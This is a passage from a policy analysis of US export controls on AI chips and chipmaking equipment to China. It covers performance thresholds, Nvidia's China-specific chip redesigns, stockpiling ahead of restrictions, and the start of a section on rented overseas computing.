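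Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the order did lasting harm because it showed foreign customers that they could lose access to American AI overnight. They point out that the Chinese developer Z.ai released a freely downloadable model the next day and advertised its availability across borders. But Z.ai must have built the model before the order, so the order can only have affected the timing and the advertising. A better test would be whether foreign customers later moved away from American models, and by how much. The government obtained commitments from Anthropic in under three weeks, so the order succeeded if the government wanted those commitments more than a lasting ban.

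Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, see the order as part of a wider swing between strict and lax controls. They think this swing combines the disadvantages of both, because China buys legally during the lax periods and American companies cannot count on a stable market when planning research. Fast instruments such as letters make these swings easier, since a second letter can undo the first without public comment or a new regulation. But formally published measures have also ended quickly.

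| Measure | Form | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rules, October 2022 | Published rule | Still the basis of the controls in 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Published rule | Never enforced, mostly repealed after 22 months |
| Checks by chip factories, January 2025 | Published rule | Still in force, tightened in November 2026 |
| H20 restriction, April 2025 | Letter to Nvidia | Reversed after about three months |
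| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Published rule | Suspended after about six weeks |
| Order on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Order to one company | Withdrawn after 18 days |

The Affiliates Rule extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year during trade talks with China. It had taken effect quickly as an interim final rule, but so had the rules of October 2022, which have lasted. The measures that ended early had all met strong resistance from companies or governments with bargaining power, which seems to explain why they ended better than speed does.

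Formal procedure makes a rule harder to remove from the regulations but does less to keep it in force. BIS took 18 months to remove the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, but needed only a press release to stop it from working. Haste also causes practical problems. If BIS had asked Anthropic beforehand, it would have learned that the company could not separate foreign users from American ones, so a ban on foreigners would shut down both models in the United States too.

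### What a delay costs when sales double every year

The importance of a delay depends on how fast the market is growing. Suppose that sales of AI chips double every year and that S chips were sold in the past year. Sales were S/2 the year before, S/4 the year before that, and so on, and the total ever sold is

S + S/2 + S/4 + S/8 + … = 2S

Half of all the chips ever sold were therefore sold in the past year, three quarters in the past two years, and 15/16 in the past four. If sales multiply by a each year, a gap that has been open for g years covers a share 1 − 1/aᵍ of all chips sold so far. With yearly doubling, a gap as long as the 22 months between the AI Diffusion Rule and the remote-access rule would cover about 72% of all chips sold, and one as long as the three days between filing and publication in November 2026 would cover about 0.5%.

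A late rule is more useful than these figures suggest if sales keep growing, because the chips sold through the gap become a smaller share of all chips sold. If sales keep doubling every year for four years after BIS closes the gap, 15/16 of all the chips sold by then will have been sold under the rule. After the rule has been in force for h years, the share sold through the gap is (1 − 1/aᵍ)/aʰ. The table applies this formula to a gap that stayed open for four years.

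| Yearly growth in sales | Share of all chips sold that the gap covers when the rule begins | Two years later | Four years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94% | 23% | 6% |
| 50% | 80% | 36% | 16% |
| 20% | 52% | 36% | 25% |

In a fast-growing market, a late rule misses a larger share of the chips sold so far, but those chips also become a small part of the total sooner. If growth slows after the rule takes effect, they remain a large part. Yearly doubling fits Nvidia's recent revenue, though some of that increase came from higher prices, and the company expects slower growth in its next fiscal year.

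If a gap in the export controls opens and chip sales double every year for the next six years, a rule that closes the gap on the first day but is lifted after three months would cover only 0.3% of the chips sold over the six years. If BIS instead takes two years to act and keeps the rule in force for the remaining four, it would cover 95%. A government that had to choose between a prompt rule and a lasting one should therefore nearly always choose the lasting one, as long as the market keeps growing at about this rate.

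The calculation covers worldwide sales, but usually only some of those chips reach the barred buyer during a gap. It also counts all chips equally, although newer ones are more powerful. Total computing power therefore grows faster than the number of chips, which strengthens both halves of the argument. More seriously, the calculation leaves out what a buyer does with the chips in the meantime. A Chinese developer that trains a model during the gap keeps the model, so computing power in the early years may count for more than a larger amount later. The calculation also leaves out buyers who see a rule coming and order early, which means that sales in the months before it takes effect weaken the rule more than ordinary growth would suggest.

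## Performance limits and the chips designed to meet them

A performance threshold is public, so a chip designer knows how powerful a chip can be before it needs a licence. Since October 2022 Nvidia has designed three chips to stay within BIS's limits and sold them in China: the A800, H800 and H20. Each time, it cut a quantity that BIS measured but kept or even improved the quantities that BIS did not measure. How fast a control loses its effect therefore depends on both how long a redesign takes and how long BIS needs to write a rule.

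### Working out total processing performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula for total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers count that as two operations, so the speed they advertise is 2 × MacTOPS. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. BIS ignores the faster speeds that manufacturers quote for "sparse" data, where the chip skips zeros.

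Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 lists two speeds for 8-bit numbers, 624 trillion operations per second and 1,248 trillion with sparsity. BIS uses the lower one, and multiplying 624 by 8 gives the A100's TPP of 4,992. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion for the H200 with sparsity. Half of that is 1,979 trillion, for a TPP of about 15,800. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* puts the H20 at 296 trillion, for a TPP of 2,368.

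The older H100 has the same TPP as the H200, but Nvidia reports that the H200 runs Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, up to 1.9 times as fast. The two chips differ mainly in memory, which doesn't affect TPP because TPP measures only arithmetic. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and reads from it at 4.8 terabytes per second, while Nvidia lists 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. In Nvidia's test, the H200 handled 32 requests at a time and the H100 handled eight.

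### The 2022 limits, the A800 and the H800

Under the October 2022 rules, a chip needed a licence only if it reached the limits for both computing power and the speed of its links to other chips. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* gives these limits as 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second (a total processing performance, or TPP, of 4,800) and 600 gigabytes per second. Fortune (2023) explains that BIS chose link speed because chips with fast links are especially suited to networking in data centres and supercomputers. Developers split the training of a large model among many chips, which have to keep exchanging results.

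The A100 reached both limits, so Nvidia slowed its links from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and named the slower version the A800. Euronews (2022) reported the new chip on 8 November, a month after the rule. Nvidia said production had begun in its third quarter, which ended on 30 October, so production began at most three weeks after the rule. Nvidia had some warning, because an American restriction in August had already put $400 million of quarterly sales at risk.

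Nvidia did the same with the H100 in March 2023, producing the H800. A Chinese industry source quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia tweaks flagship chips to skip China's export ban* (2023) put the H800's link speed at about half the H100's 900 gigabytes per second, while CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* puts it at 300. Both figures are well below the 600 limit, so the H800 could be sold to China even though its computing power, apparently unchanged from the H100's, was more than three times the TPP limit. According to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it.

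The effect of slower links depends on how long the chips spend waiting for one another. If exchanging data takes up 20% of a training run, halving the link speed makes the run 20% longer. Engineers can reduce the loss by letting the chips calculate while data is in transit. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on Nvidia chips, most of them H800s and H20s. The H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it.

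### The 2023 revision and the H20

BIS announced new limits on 17 October 2023, explaining that some chips not covered by the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training AI models as those that were. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that BIS removed the link-speed test around which Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips. (BIS said in reply to a public comment that it was keeping the test, but the new entry for AI chips does not include it.) A chip could now require a licence because of its TPP alone. BIS also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

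| TPP | Performance density | Data-centre chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |

BIS added the density test to stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four equal pieces, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would stay at about 19 and every piece would still need a licence. Nvidia would have to cut the chip into ten to get the TPP of each piece below 1,600.

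The H20 falls outside all four rows of the table. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below 2,400, so only the two density limits of 3.2 and 5.92 could restrict it. To stay below 3.2, it needs an area of more than 740 square millimetres. Nvidia's Hopper processor measures about 814, which gives the H20 a density of 2.9. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports that only 78 of the design's 144 groups of cores are active. Nvidia met the density limit by using a large chip with nearly half its cores inactive. A chip smaller than 740 square millimetres with the same computing power would have needed less silicon but exceeded the limit.

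| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 40 or 80 | 1.6 to 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | As A100 | As A100 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,832 | About half the H100's | As H100 | As H100 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 96 | 4.0 |

Nvidia gave the H20 85% less computing power than the H100. It restored the full link speed, because BIS no longer limited it, and included more and faster memory than the H100 has.

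### Why the H20 is good at running models

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If the chip stores each parameter as an 8-bit number, a model with P parameters takes up P bytes, and producing a token takes about 2P operations. The chip can serve several requests with one reading of the parameters, but it has to do the arithmetic for each of them. For a chip that does F operations per second and reads B bytes per second, the time needed to produce one token for each of b requests is the longer of

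P/B (reading) and 2Pb/F (arithmetic)

The two are equal when b = F/(2B). For the H20 that is 296/(2 × 4.0), or 37 requests, and for the H100 it is 1,979/(2 × 3.35), or about 295. With fewer requests, memory bandwidth limits speed and extra computing power goes unused. The table gives the resulting upper limits for a model with 70 billion parameters.

| Simultaneous requests | H20, tokens per second | H100, tokens per second |
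|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 32 | 1,830 | 1,530 |
| 100 | 2,110 | 4,790 |
| 300 | 2,110 | 14,100 |

So the H20 is about a fifth faster than the H100 until it serves about 44 requests at once, after which it falls far behind. Real chips are slower than this calculation suggests. It also leaves out the memory that each conversation uses, and the H20 has more memory to spare. Training, like reading a long prompt, processes many tokens at once, so the H20 is slower there by the full gap in arithmetic speed.

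This explains why comparisons of the H20 and H100 disagree so widely. The Washington think tank ITIF calls the two chips comparable in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) puts the H20 at three quarters of the H100's performance, close to Wccftech's headline figure. For training, the 15% implied by the TPP figures is a better guide.

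Chinese developers have still trained models on H20s. Gupta and colleagues found that Tencent used them to train Hunyuan-Large, a language model released in November 2024. Tencent activated only part of the model for each token, did much of the arithmetic on 16-bit numbers and divided the model's data among many chips. Gupta and colleagues conclude that better software can overcome a hardware limit. But developers with H100s can use the same techniques, and at equal efficiency Tencent would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100. The H20 limit therefore did not keep Tencent from training a strong model, but the training may have cost much more than it would have cost an American competitor.

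BIS has since included memory bandwidth in its controls. The letter that halted H20 sales for three months in 2025 also covered other chips with the same memory bandwidth or link speed, and the January 2026 rule on the H200 limits both TPP and memory bandwidth.

### How a fixed limit ages

Nvidia was selling the A100 by 2020 and released the H100 in 2022, so a chip generation then lasted about two years. BIS revised its limits after one year, which was quick by comparison, but Nvidia could adapt an existing chip in weeks when it only had to slow the links. The H20 took longer. It went into mass production in the second quarter of 2024, more than four months after the new limits took effect, and then sold for about a year before the halt.

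Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary under President Biden, had promised a much faster response. If a company redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that enabled AI work in China, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day." *All In* (2023), by the research firm Rhodium Group, summed up the message to chip designers as "don't even bother". Nvidia went ahead with a redesign anyway, and was probably right to, because it got a year of sales.

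A fixed performance limit falls further behind the best chips as they improve. The TPP limit of 4,800 was 96% of the A100's performance but only 30% of the H100's. If every two-year generation brought the same gain, the limit would fall to about 10% of the best chip's performance in 2024 and 3% in 2026. Buyers restricted to lawful chips would fall further behind each year even if BIS left the limit unchanged.

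Ordinary products also improve and eventually reach the limit. A laptop processor with a twentieth of the H100's TPP, or about 790, would pass 4,800 in a little over three years if it improved at the same rate. High-performance gaming chips had already passed it by October 2023, according to CSET. BIS anticipated the problem and exempted chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, as long as their TPP is below 4,800. If their TPP is higher, the seller has to notify BIS before exporting them to China. The exemption delays the problem, but its limit is also fixed.

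### Computer export limits in the 1990s

American officials had faced this problem before. In the 1990s they restricted computer exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996, sellers needed a licence to supply civilian buyers in China with computers rated above 7,000. By early 2001 the government had raised the limit to 85,000, a twelvefold increase in five years, because ordinary computers kept reaching it. Apple advertised its 1999 desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as powerful enough to fall under the controls.

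Policy lag worked in the opposite direction then, because the government was late to loosen limits that had begun to catch common products. Congress added to the delay by requiring a six-month wait before some increases took effect. Limits on whole computers still exist but are now measured in weighted teraflops. According to a comment that BIS answered in its 2023 rule, the limit was about to rise from 29 to 70.

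The comparison with AI chips is weakest on supply. Many companies in the 1990s built computers from mass-market processors, so a buyer refused by one could try another or link several small machines together. A buyer refused an Nvidia chip has far fewer alternatives. The old limits also applied to the combined speed of all the processors in a computer. BIS now judges each AI chip separately, so a company can install any number of H20s without any of them exceeding the limit.

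The purpose of the limits has also changed. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in 2022 that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large a lead as possible". To maintain a steady lead, officials had to raise the limits as technology advanced. If they want the largest possible lead, a limit that falls further behind current technology every year serves that goal, at least until it starts to restrict laptops.

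### Compliance or circumvention

CSIS lists the A800 and H800 under "legal circumvention", but they can also be seen as compliance. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* says one of the controls' three aims was to protect American companies' revenue by letting them keep selling less advanced chips to China. On that view, a threshold should lead companies to make weaker chips. Nvidia said in 2022 that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. ITIF complains that the government punished companies that had followed its rules by later changing those rules, and estimates that the 2025 halt on the H20 cost Nvidia $5.5 billion.

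This defence fits the H20 better than the H800. With the H20, Nvidia gave up most of the chip's value for training, which had worried BIS most. The H800 kept its full computing power, so it was lawful but not much weaker. But BIS wrote the test the H800 passed, and could have required a licence for any chip above 4,800 from the start, as it did a year later.

Threatening to ban chips that meet the performance limit discourages companies from designing them. A company will only develop a weaker chip if it expects to sell it for long enough to earn back the money it spent. Without that chip, its Chinese customers will turn to smugglers, foreign data centres or Chinese chips.

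### Moving limits and limits on quantity

BIS could define its limit as a share of the best chip on the market. If it had set the share at 30% when the H100 was new, ordinary products would be unlikely to reach the limit, and companies could plan for it. But the best chip that could be lawfully exported would improve as fast as the best chip overall. At the rate of improvement from the A100 to the H100, the best exportable chip would be ten times as powerful after four years. Officials would also have to decide when a new product becomes the reference, which would give its manufacturer some influence over the rule.

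John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, proposed a different standard in 2025, a "rolling technical threshold" tied to the chips China can make itself. American companies could then sell chips slightly better than Chinese ones and take customers from Chinese manufacturers. The threshold would be hard to apply, because outsiders know little about how many good chips Chinese factories produce, and both governments would have reasons to misstate the number.

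Scheduled revision would be simpler. BIS has promised to review its limits regularly but has set no dates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out a similar weakness in the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act provides for updates to that threshold but gives no formula for making them. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the threshold tenfold and review it periodically, but also reports that the computing power used for leading models doubles about every six months. At that rate, a tenfold increase lasts about 20 months. A chip limit would last somewhat longer, because individual chips improve more slowly than the total computing power used in training, but it would also need repeated revision.

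A limit on total TPP would remove most of the incentive to redesign chips, because two chips with half the TPP would use up as much of the allowance as one chip with the full amount. The AI Diffusion Rule would have worked this way for about 120 countries, though not for China. The standard cap was 790 million TPP per country up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS, already short of staff, would have had to keep count of the chips in each country, including those that owners resold or moved.

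Even such a cap depends on what BIS chooses to measure. A country could have used its whole allowance on about 334,000 H20s instead of 50,000 H100s. It would have had to buy and power nearly seven times as many chips, but it would have received eight times the memory bandwidth for the same TPP.

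## Buying before a restriction takes effect

Instead of buying a redesigned chip, a Chinese company can stockpile the original, buying more than it currently needs before an expected restriction takes effect. According to CSIS, Huawei built up several years' supply of critical American chips before the United States tightened its restrictions on the company in 2020. Even when a rule takes effect on schedule, its target may have enough stock to carry on for a year or more.

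### When early buying pays

Suppose a company will need a component in a year's time. If it buys now, it pays interest, storage and insurance, which come to a share h of the price. If it waits, there is a chance p of a ban, after which the component will cost a share m more from a smuggler or a foreign middleman. Buying early pays if

p × m > h, or p > h/m

With a holding cost of 15% and a later premium of 60%, the break-even chance is 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

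The same rule determines how much to stock, because holding costs grow with time. Keeping a component for t years costs about 15% × t, so the company should buy enough to meet its needs for the next p × m/h years, which is 4p years here.

| Chance of a ban | Supply worth buying now |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1 year |
| 50% | 2 years |
| 100% | 4 years |

The last row describes a rule that the government has published but not yet applied. A company that can use the goods immediately pays little to hold them, so even a small chance of a ban is reason enough to buy. If no smuggler can supply the component, m is the profit the company loses by going without it, which may be several times the component's price.

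### Leaks, talks and grace periods

Buyers often get months of warning. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that the United States was likely to restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and BIS published the rule on 2 December. CSIS reports that CXMT, China's leading maker of computer memory, began buying equipment to make HBM in February 2024, shortly after American commentators had called such equipment a logical next target. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, adds that CXMT bought years' worth of tools that year because it expected to be put on the Entity List, although BIS left it off.

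During a grace period, buyers know that a restriction is coming and can still legally take deliveries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December, but exporters of HBM and the newly restricted equipment had until 31 December to comply.

Rules that let companies complete existing contracts lengthen the window further, because a company can order early and take delivery after the restriction takes effect. They also encourage companies to order more than they are sure to need. Negotiations between governments also give buyers more time, since buyers hear of an agreement long before each country makes it law.

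### Dutch lithography machines in 2023

In January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to an American request to restrict chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government published its rule on 30 June. According to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023), the company needed licences to export the NXT:2000i, a lithography machine that prints circuit patterns on silicon, and its successors. Licensing began on 1 September, but ASML had permission to keep shipping to China until the end of the year. TMTPost's *ASML* (2023) reports that the company expected essentially no licences after that. Chinese buyers therefore had six months from the rule's publication, and about eleven from the agreement, to take delivery.

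In November 2023 China imported 16 Dutch lithography machines for $762.7 million, 1,050% more by value than a year earlier, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's imports of Dutch chip-making equipment surged tenfold in November*. TechNode (2023), citing the same newspaper, gives $7.627 billion, ten times the correct figure. At that total, each machine would have cost an average of $477 million instead of $48 million. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, puts the price in the tens of millions of euros, which fits the lower figure.

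The percentage is correct but easy to misread, because it implies imports of only about $66 million in November 2022, the price of one or two machines. Annual numbers are steadier. DigiTimes, using Chinese customs data, counts 93 Dutch machines in 2021, 78 in 2022 and 176 in 2023.

Tordoir called the surge a buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up", but ASML attributed most of its 2023 shipments to China to orders from 2022. In a call with investors, recorded in Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, ASML said it had delivered well under half of what Chinese customers wanted over the previous two years and could catch up in 2023 because customers elsewhere were postponing their orders. If those two years were 2021 and 2022, when China received 171 Dutch machines, the unfilled orders came to more than 171, about as many as China imported in all of 2023.

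Because of the backlog, the surge in deliveries is a poor guide to when Chinese companies decided to buy. Jan-Peter Kleinhans, a researcher at a German think tank quoted by TechNode, estimated that machines shipped in late 2023 had been on order since the middle of 2022, before the American rules of that October. The companies may still have been stockpiling, as they may have ordered so much in 2022 because they feared a ban.

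Deliveries also held up after the deadline. Tom's Hardware's *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket* reports deliveries of 32 machines in January and February 2024, down 44.8% from the previous quarter. That implies 58 machines in the last three months of 2023, so the monthly rate fell only from about 19 to 16. ASML could still sell older models, which the 2023 Dutch rule did not cover.

China's imports of all chipmaking equipment followed a similar course. They reached $25.9 billion in the first seven months of 2024, up 44% from $18 billion a year earlier, according to Bloomberg figures reported by Mobile World Live. They were only 20% higher than in the same months of 2022. Tsui (2024), in *China races to buy chip-making equipment as US cracks down on exports*, puts imports for all of 2023 at almost $40 billion, so nearly $22 billion came in the last five months of that year.

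| Period | Average monthly imports |
|---|---|
| January to July 2023 | $2.6 billion |
| August to December 2023 | $4.4 billion |
| January to July 2024 | $3.7 billion |

Chinese imports of the machines stayed well above their earlier level after the Dutch deadline. If companies had only brought forward purchases to beat the deadline, imports should have dropped below that level afterwards. Either buyers now feared the next restriction, or they were building factories that needed the machines.

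Sterling and Vifflin report that ASML's finance chief ruled out stockpiling in 2025 because the machines the company ships end up in chip factories. American lawmakers argued that China was buying more than it needed. A factory can install a machine years before needing it, so figures on how heavily Chinese factories use their machines would be better evidence than the machines' location.

### The European Commission's study

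*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the Commission's research service, tries to separate the effect of American controls from other changes in trade. It uses monthly export data for the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia from January 2017 to August 2024. The data cover 32 categories of chips, silicon wafers and chipmaking equipment. Four sets of American restrictions fall within the period, in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023. The paper excludes restrictions on named companies.

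They compared exports of controlled goods to China both with exports of the same goods to other countries and with exports of uncontrolled goods to China. If sales of a controlled machine grow by 80% in China and 20% elsewhere, while uncontrolled goods grow equally in both, the estimated effect is a 50% increase (1.8/1.2). This method removes the effects of worldwide booms and general changes in trade with China, but not of a rise in Chinese demand specific to the controlled goods.

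| Exports to China | Estimated effect of the controls |
|---|---|
| American chips | −21.6% |
| American equipment | No clear change |
| Other countries' chips | No clear change |
| Other countries' equipment | +66.2% |
| – European Union | +139% |
| – Singapore | +94% |
| – Japan | +65% |
| – Taiwan | −37.7% |

Of the two main results, the fall in American chip exports is less certain than the rise in other countries' equipment exports. The margin of error for the fall runs from a 39% drop to no change, although a second method that counts only continuing trade gives a clearer drop of 36%. The rise, worth about $11.45 billion a year, has a range of 38% to 100%. It shrinks to about 37% in a stricter test that accounts for shifts in Chinese demand between broad groups of products.

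The increase in equipment exports was small at first and grew after about eight months. TechNode (2023), using Nikkei's figures, reports that machines arrive six months to a year after they are ordered, so the delay may be the delivery time of orders that Chinese companies placed when the rules came out. Bonnet and colleagues found no unusual rise in other countries' exports before the American rules. If the purchases made after the rules were stockpiling, the buyers were anticipating Dutch and Japanese restrictions.

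Other countries' chip exports rose by about 16% in the month a rule began and were about 36% lower ten months later. Early buying would produce this pattern, but Taiwanese companies' growing compliance with American rules could also explain the later drop.

The study cannot show how much of the equipment went into stock and how much replaced purchases from American suppliers. A simple change of supplier should have reduced American equipment exports, but the study found no clear reduction, which suggests extra buying. However, CSIS reports that American manufacturers had also moved production abroad, partly to continue supplying China. A machine that an American company makes in Singapore counts as a Singaporean export, so some of the apparent gain by foreign rivals may be sales by American companies.

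Later data would help distinguish stockpiling, which should end in a slump, from a change of supplier, which should last. The data stop about nine months after the last set of rules, which is too soon to tell. The customs categories are also broad. One combines Nvidia's AI chips with ordinary processors and controllers, so the 21.6% figure does not measure how far AI chip sales fell.

### High-bandwidth memory in 2024

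The evidence of stockpiling is much more direct for HBM. In early August 2024, *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024) cited three people who said that Huawei, Baidu and other companies were stockpiling it. The companies had been buying more since the start of the year, and one source put China's share of Samsung's HBM revenue at about 30% in the first half of 2024. Most of them wanted a version two generations old, which Samsung had available because American AI companies were buying mainly from its competitors.

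Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 11.4 million stacks of HBM directly to China, 7 million of them in the month between the rule's announcement and its compliance date. Elsewhere they describe the rush as lasting a quarter, so one month may be too short. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* values the 7 million stacks at more than $1 billion.

Including stacks from other suppliers, China had 13 million, which Patel and colleagues estimate is enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's best AI chip, the Ascend 910C. At that rate, the stacks from the grace period would supply about 860,000 chips. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make 805,000 Ascend chips of all types in 2025, so the stacks from the 29-day grace period may have been enough for more than a year of its production.

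The stockpiling rule applies well to HBM, which accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers. A manufacturer without HBM is left with an unfinished chip on which it has already spent about as much as the HBM would have cost. If it counts only that loss, m is 100%, and buying early pays once the chance of a ban exceeds 15%. Counting the lost sale as well lowers that threshold.

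Stockpiling delayed the restriction's effect but did not cancel it. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stockpiled foreign memory to run out by the end of that year. They estimated that CXMT could then make about 2 million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and that Huawei could have made more than 5 million chips with unlimited memory. These are one firm's forecasts, and smuggling or faster progress at CXMT would make them wrong.

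### H20 orders in early 2025

Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips in the first three months of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* compares this with Nvidia's average revenue from China of about $4.3 billion a quarter in the previous year. The comparison slightly overstates the surge, because orders can take several quarters to become revenue.

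Fear of a ban was only one motive. *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips*, a Reuters story in The Standard, attributes the demand to the popularity of DeepSeek's low-cost AI models, which companies needed chips to run. Buyers could use the H20s immediately, so the same order could meet current needs and secure chips before a ban.

Many of the chips may not have arrived before the halt in April. TechNode's *Chinese tech giants secured NVIDIA H20 shipments worth billions* (2025), citing Nikkei Asia, gives a lower total of $12 billion for a million chips ordered by the three largest buyers, and reports that Nvidia had shipped only several billion dollars' worth. BIS's letter stopped the remaining shipments without a grace period. Chinese companies could therefore stockpile in response to rumours, but unlike the buyers of HBM, they did not get a final month to stock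 up before the restriction took effect.

### How a stockpile loses value

The 25% break-even chance assumes that the component's price stays the same. AI chips usually get cheaper, so a company that waits may pay less. If the price falls by a share f over the year, buying early pays only if

p > [(1 + h)/(1 − f) − 1]/m

| Change in price over the year | Chance of a ban needed |
|---|---|
| Up 10% | 8% |
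| None | 25% |
| Down 10% | 46% |
| Down 30% | Never worthwhile |

With prices falling by 30% a year, a company should not store chips even if it is certain of a ban. Chinese buyers do better to install their chips straight away, as they would have done with the H20s. In a shortage like that of autumn 2026, when rents were rising even for old chips, a small risk of a ban would justify a large stockpile.

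Old chips can remain useful for some time. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, DeepSeek reportedly trained a leading May 2024 model on A100s it had bought before October 2022. Still, if a chip's earning power falls 30% a year, only 24% of it remains after four years. A fixed stock also quickly becomes small relative to the market when sales double every year.

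Chipmaking equipment keeps its value much better than chips do. A company that buys a year's supply of chips early gains one year, but a factory that buys its machines early can make new chips for as long as the machines run, including designs that did not exist when it bought them. Patel and colleagues note that ASML's older NXT:1980 machines, which some Chinese factories may still buy, can make chips of the same class as Huawei's processors. A late restriction on machines therefore probably does more lasting harm than an equally late one on chips.

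The seller cannot take a machine back, but governments can sometimes restrict what the machine needs to keep running. BIS's December 2024 rule confirmed that the controls on software and hardware also cover the digital keys that renew a customer's licence to use them. A stockpile is less secure if it depends on these renewals or on foreign spare parts.

### Immediate bans and joint action

BIS could end grace periods. Its December 2024 rule applied the software key provisions immediately and delayed only some of the others, so BIS can choose item by item. By SemiAnalysis's figures, an immediate ban on HBM would have stopped up to 61% of Samsung's direct shipments but would not have affected the other 4.4 million stacks.

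Sellers are the first to bear the cost of an immediate restriction. Nvidia's shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading when it announced the halt on the H20 (Fortune, 2025). An immediate Dutch ban in June 2023 would have forced ASML to break contracts with customers who had already waited more than a year. Companies also need time to work out what a complicated rule covers. BIS could keep the grace period but limit each exporter to its usual monthly shipments. Companies would still have time to set up their checks, but under that limit Samsung could not have shipped most of its total in a single month.

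Secrecy would prevent the earlier warning, but BIS consults companies and other governments to learn whether a rule will work, and any of these conversations can leak. This conflict between secrecy and consultation is hard to avoid with allies. Patel and colleagues complain that Japan and the Netherlands often match American equipment controls six months late or never, while Chinese companies rush to order years' worth of machines from those two countries. Bonnet and colleagues also recommend coordination, but the coordinated agreement of January 2023 gave China most of a year's notice.

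The United States can shorten the gap by first claiming authority over foreign machines and then exempting countries that adopt equivalent rules. BIS included such an exemption in its December 2024 rule. An ally can act quickly when American law already covers the same goods, as the Netherlands did in September 2024 with a licence requirement that took effect the day after publication. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) explains that the company would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the American government for licences to export two older models. Because these machines already needed an American licence, buyers had no unrestricted period in which to buy them before the Dutch rule began.

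This approach strains relations with allies, because their companies lose sales under a law their own governments did not make. CSIS cites an unconfirmed report that Japan objected to restrictions on CXMT, a large customer of Japanese equipment makers. If an ally resents the pressure enough to approve exports that Washington would refuse, China won't need to stockpile that ally's machines.

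## Rented computing and resale through third countries

A company that stockpiles chips pays for them in advance and owns them while they become outdated. A Chinese company can avoid both by renting chips that somebody else owns abroad, so no chips enter China. It sends its data over a network to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, where the chips do the computing, and then downloads the results, including the model's weights if it has trained a model.

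### Why renting was not an export

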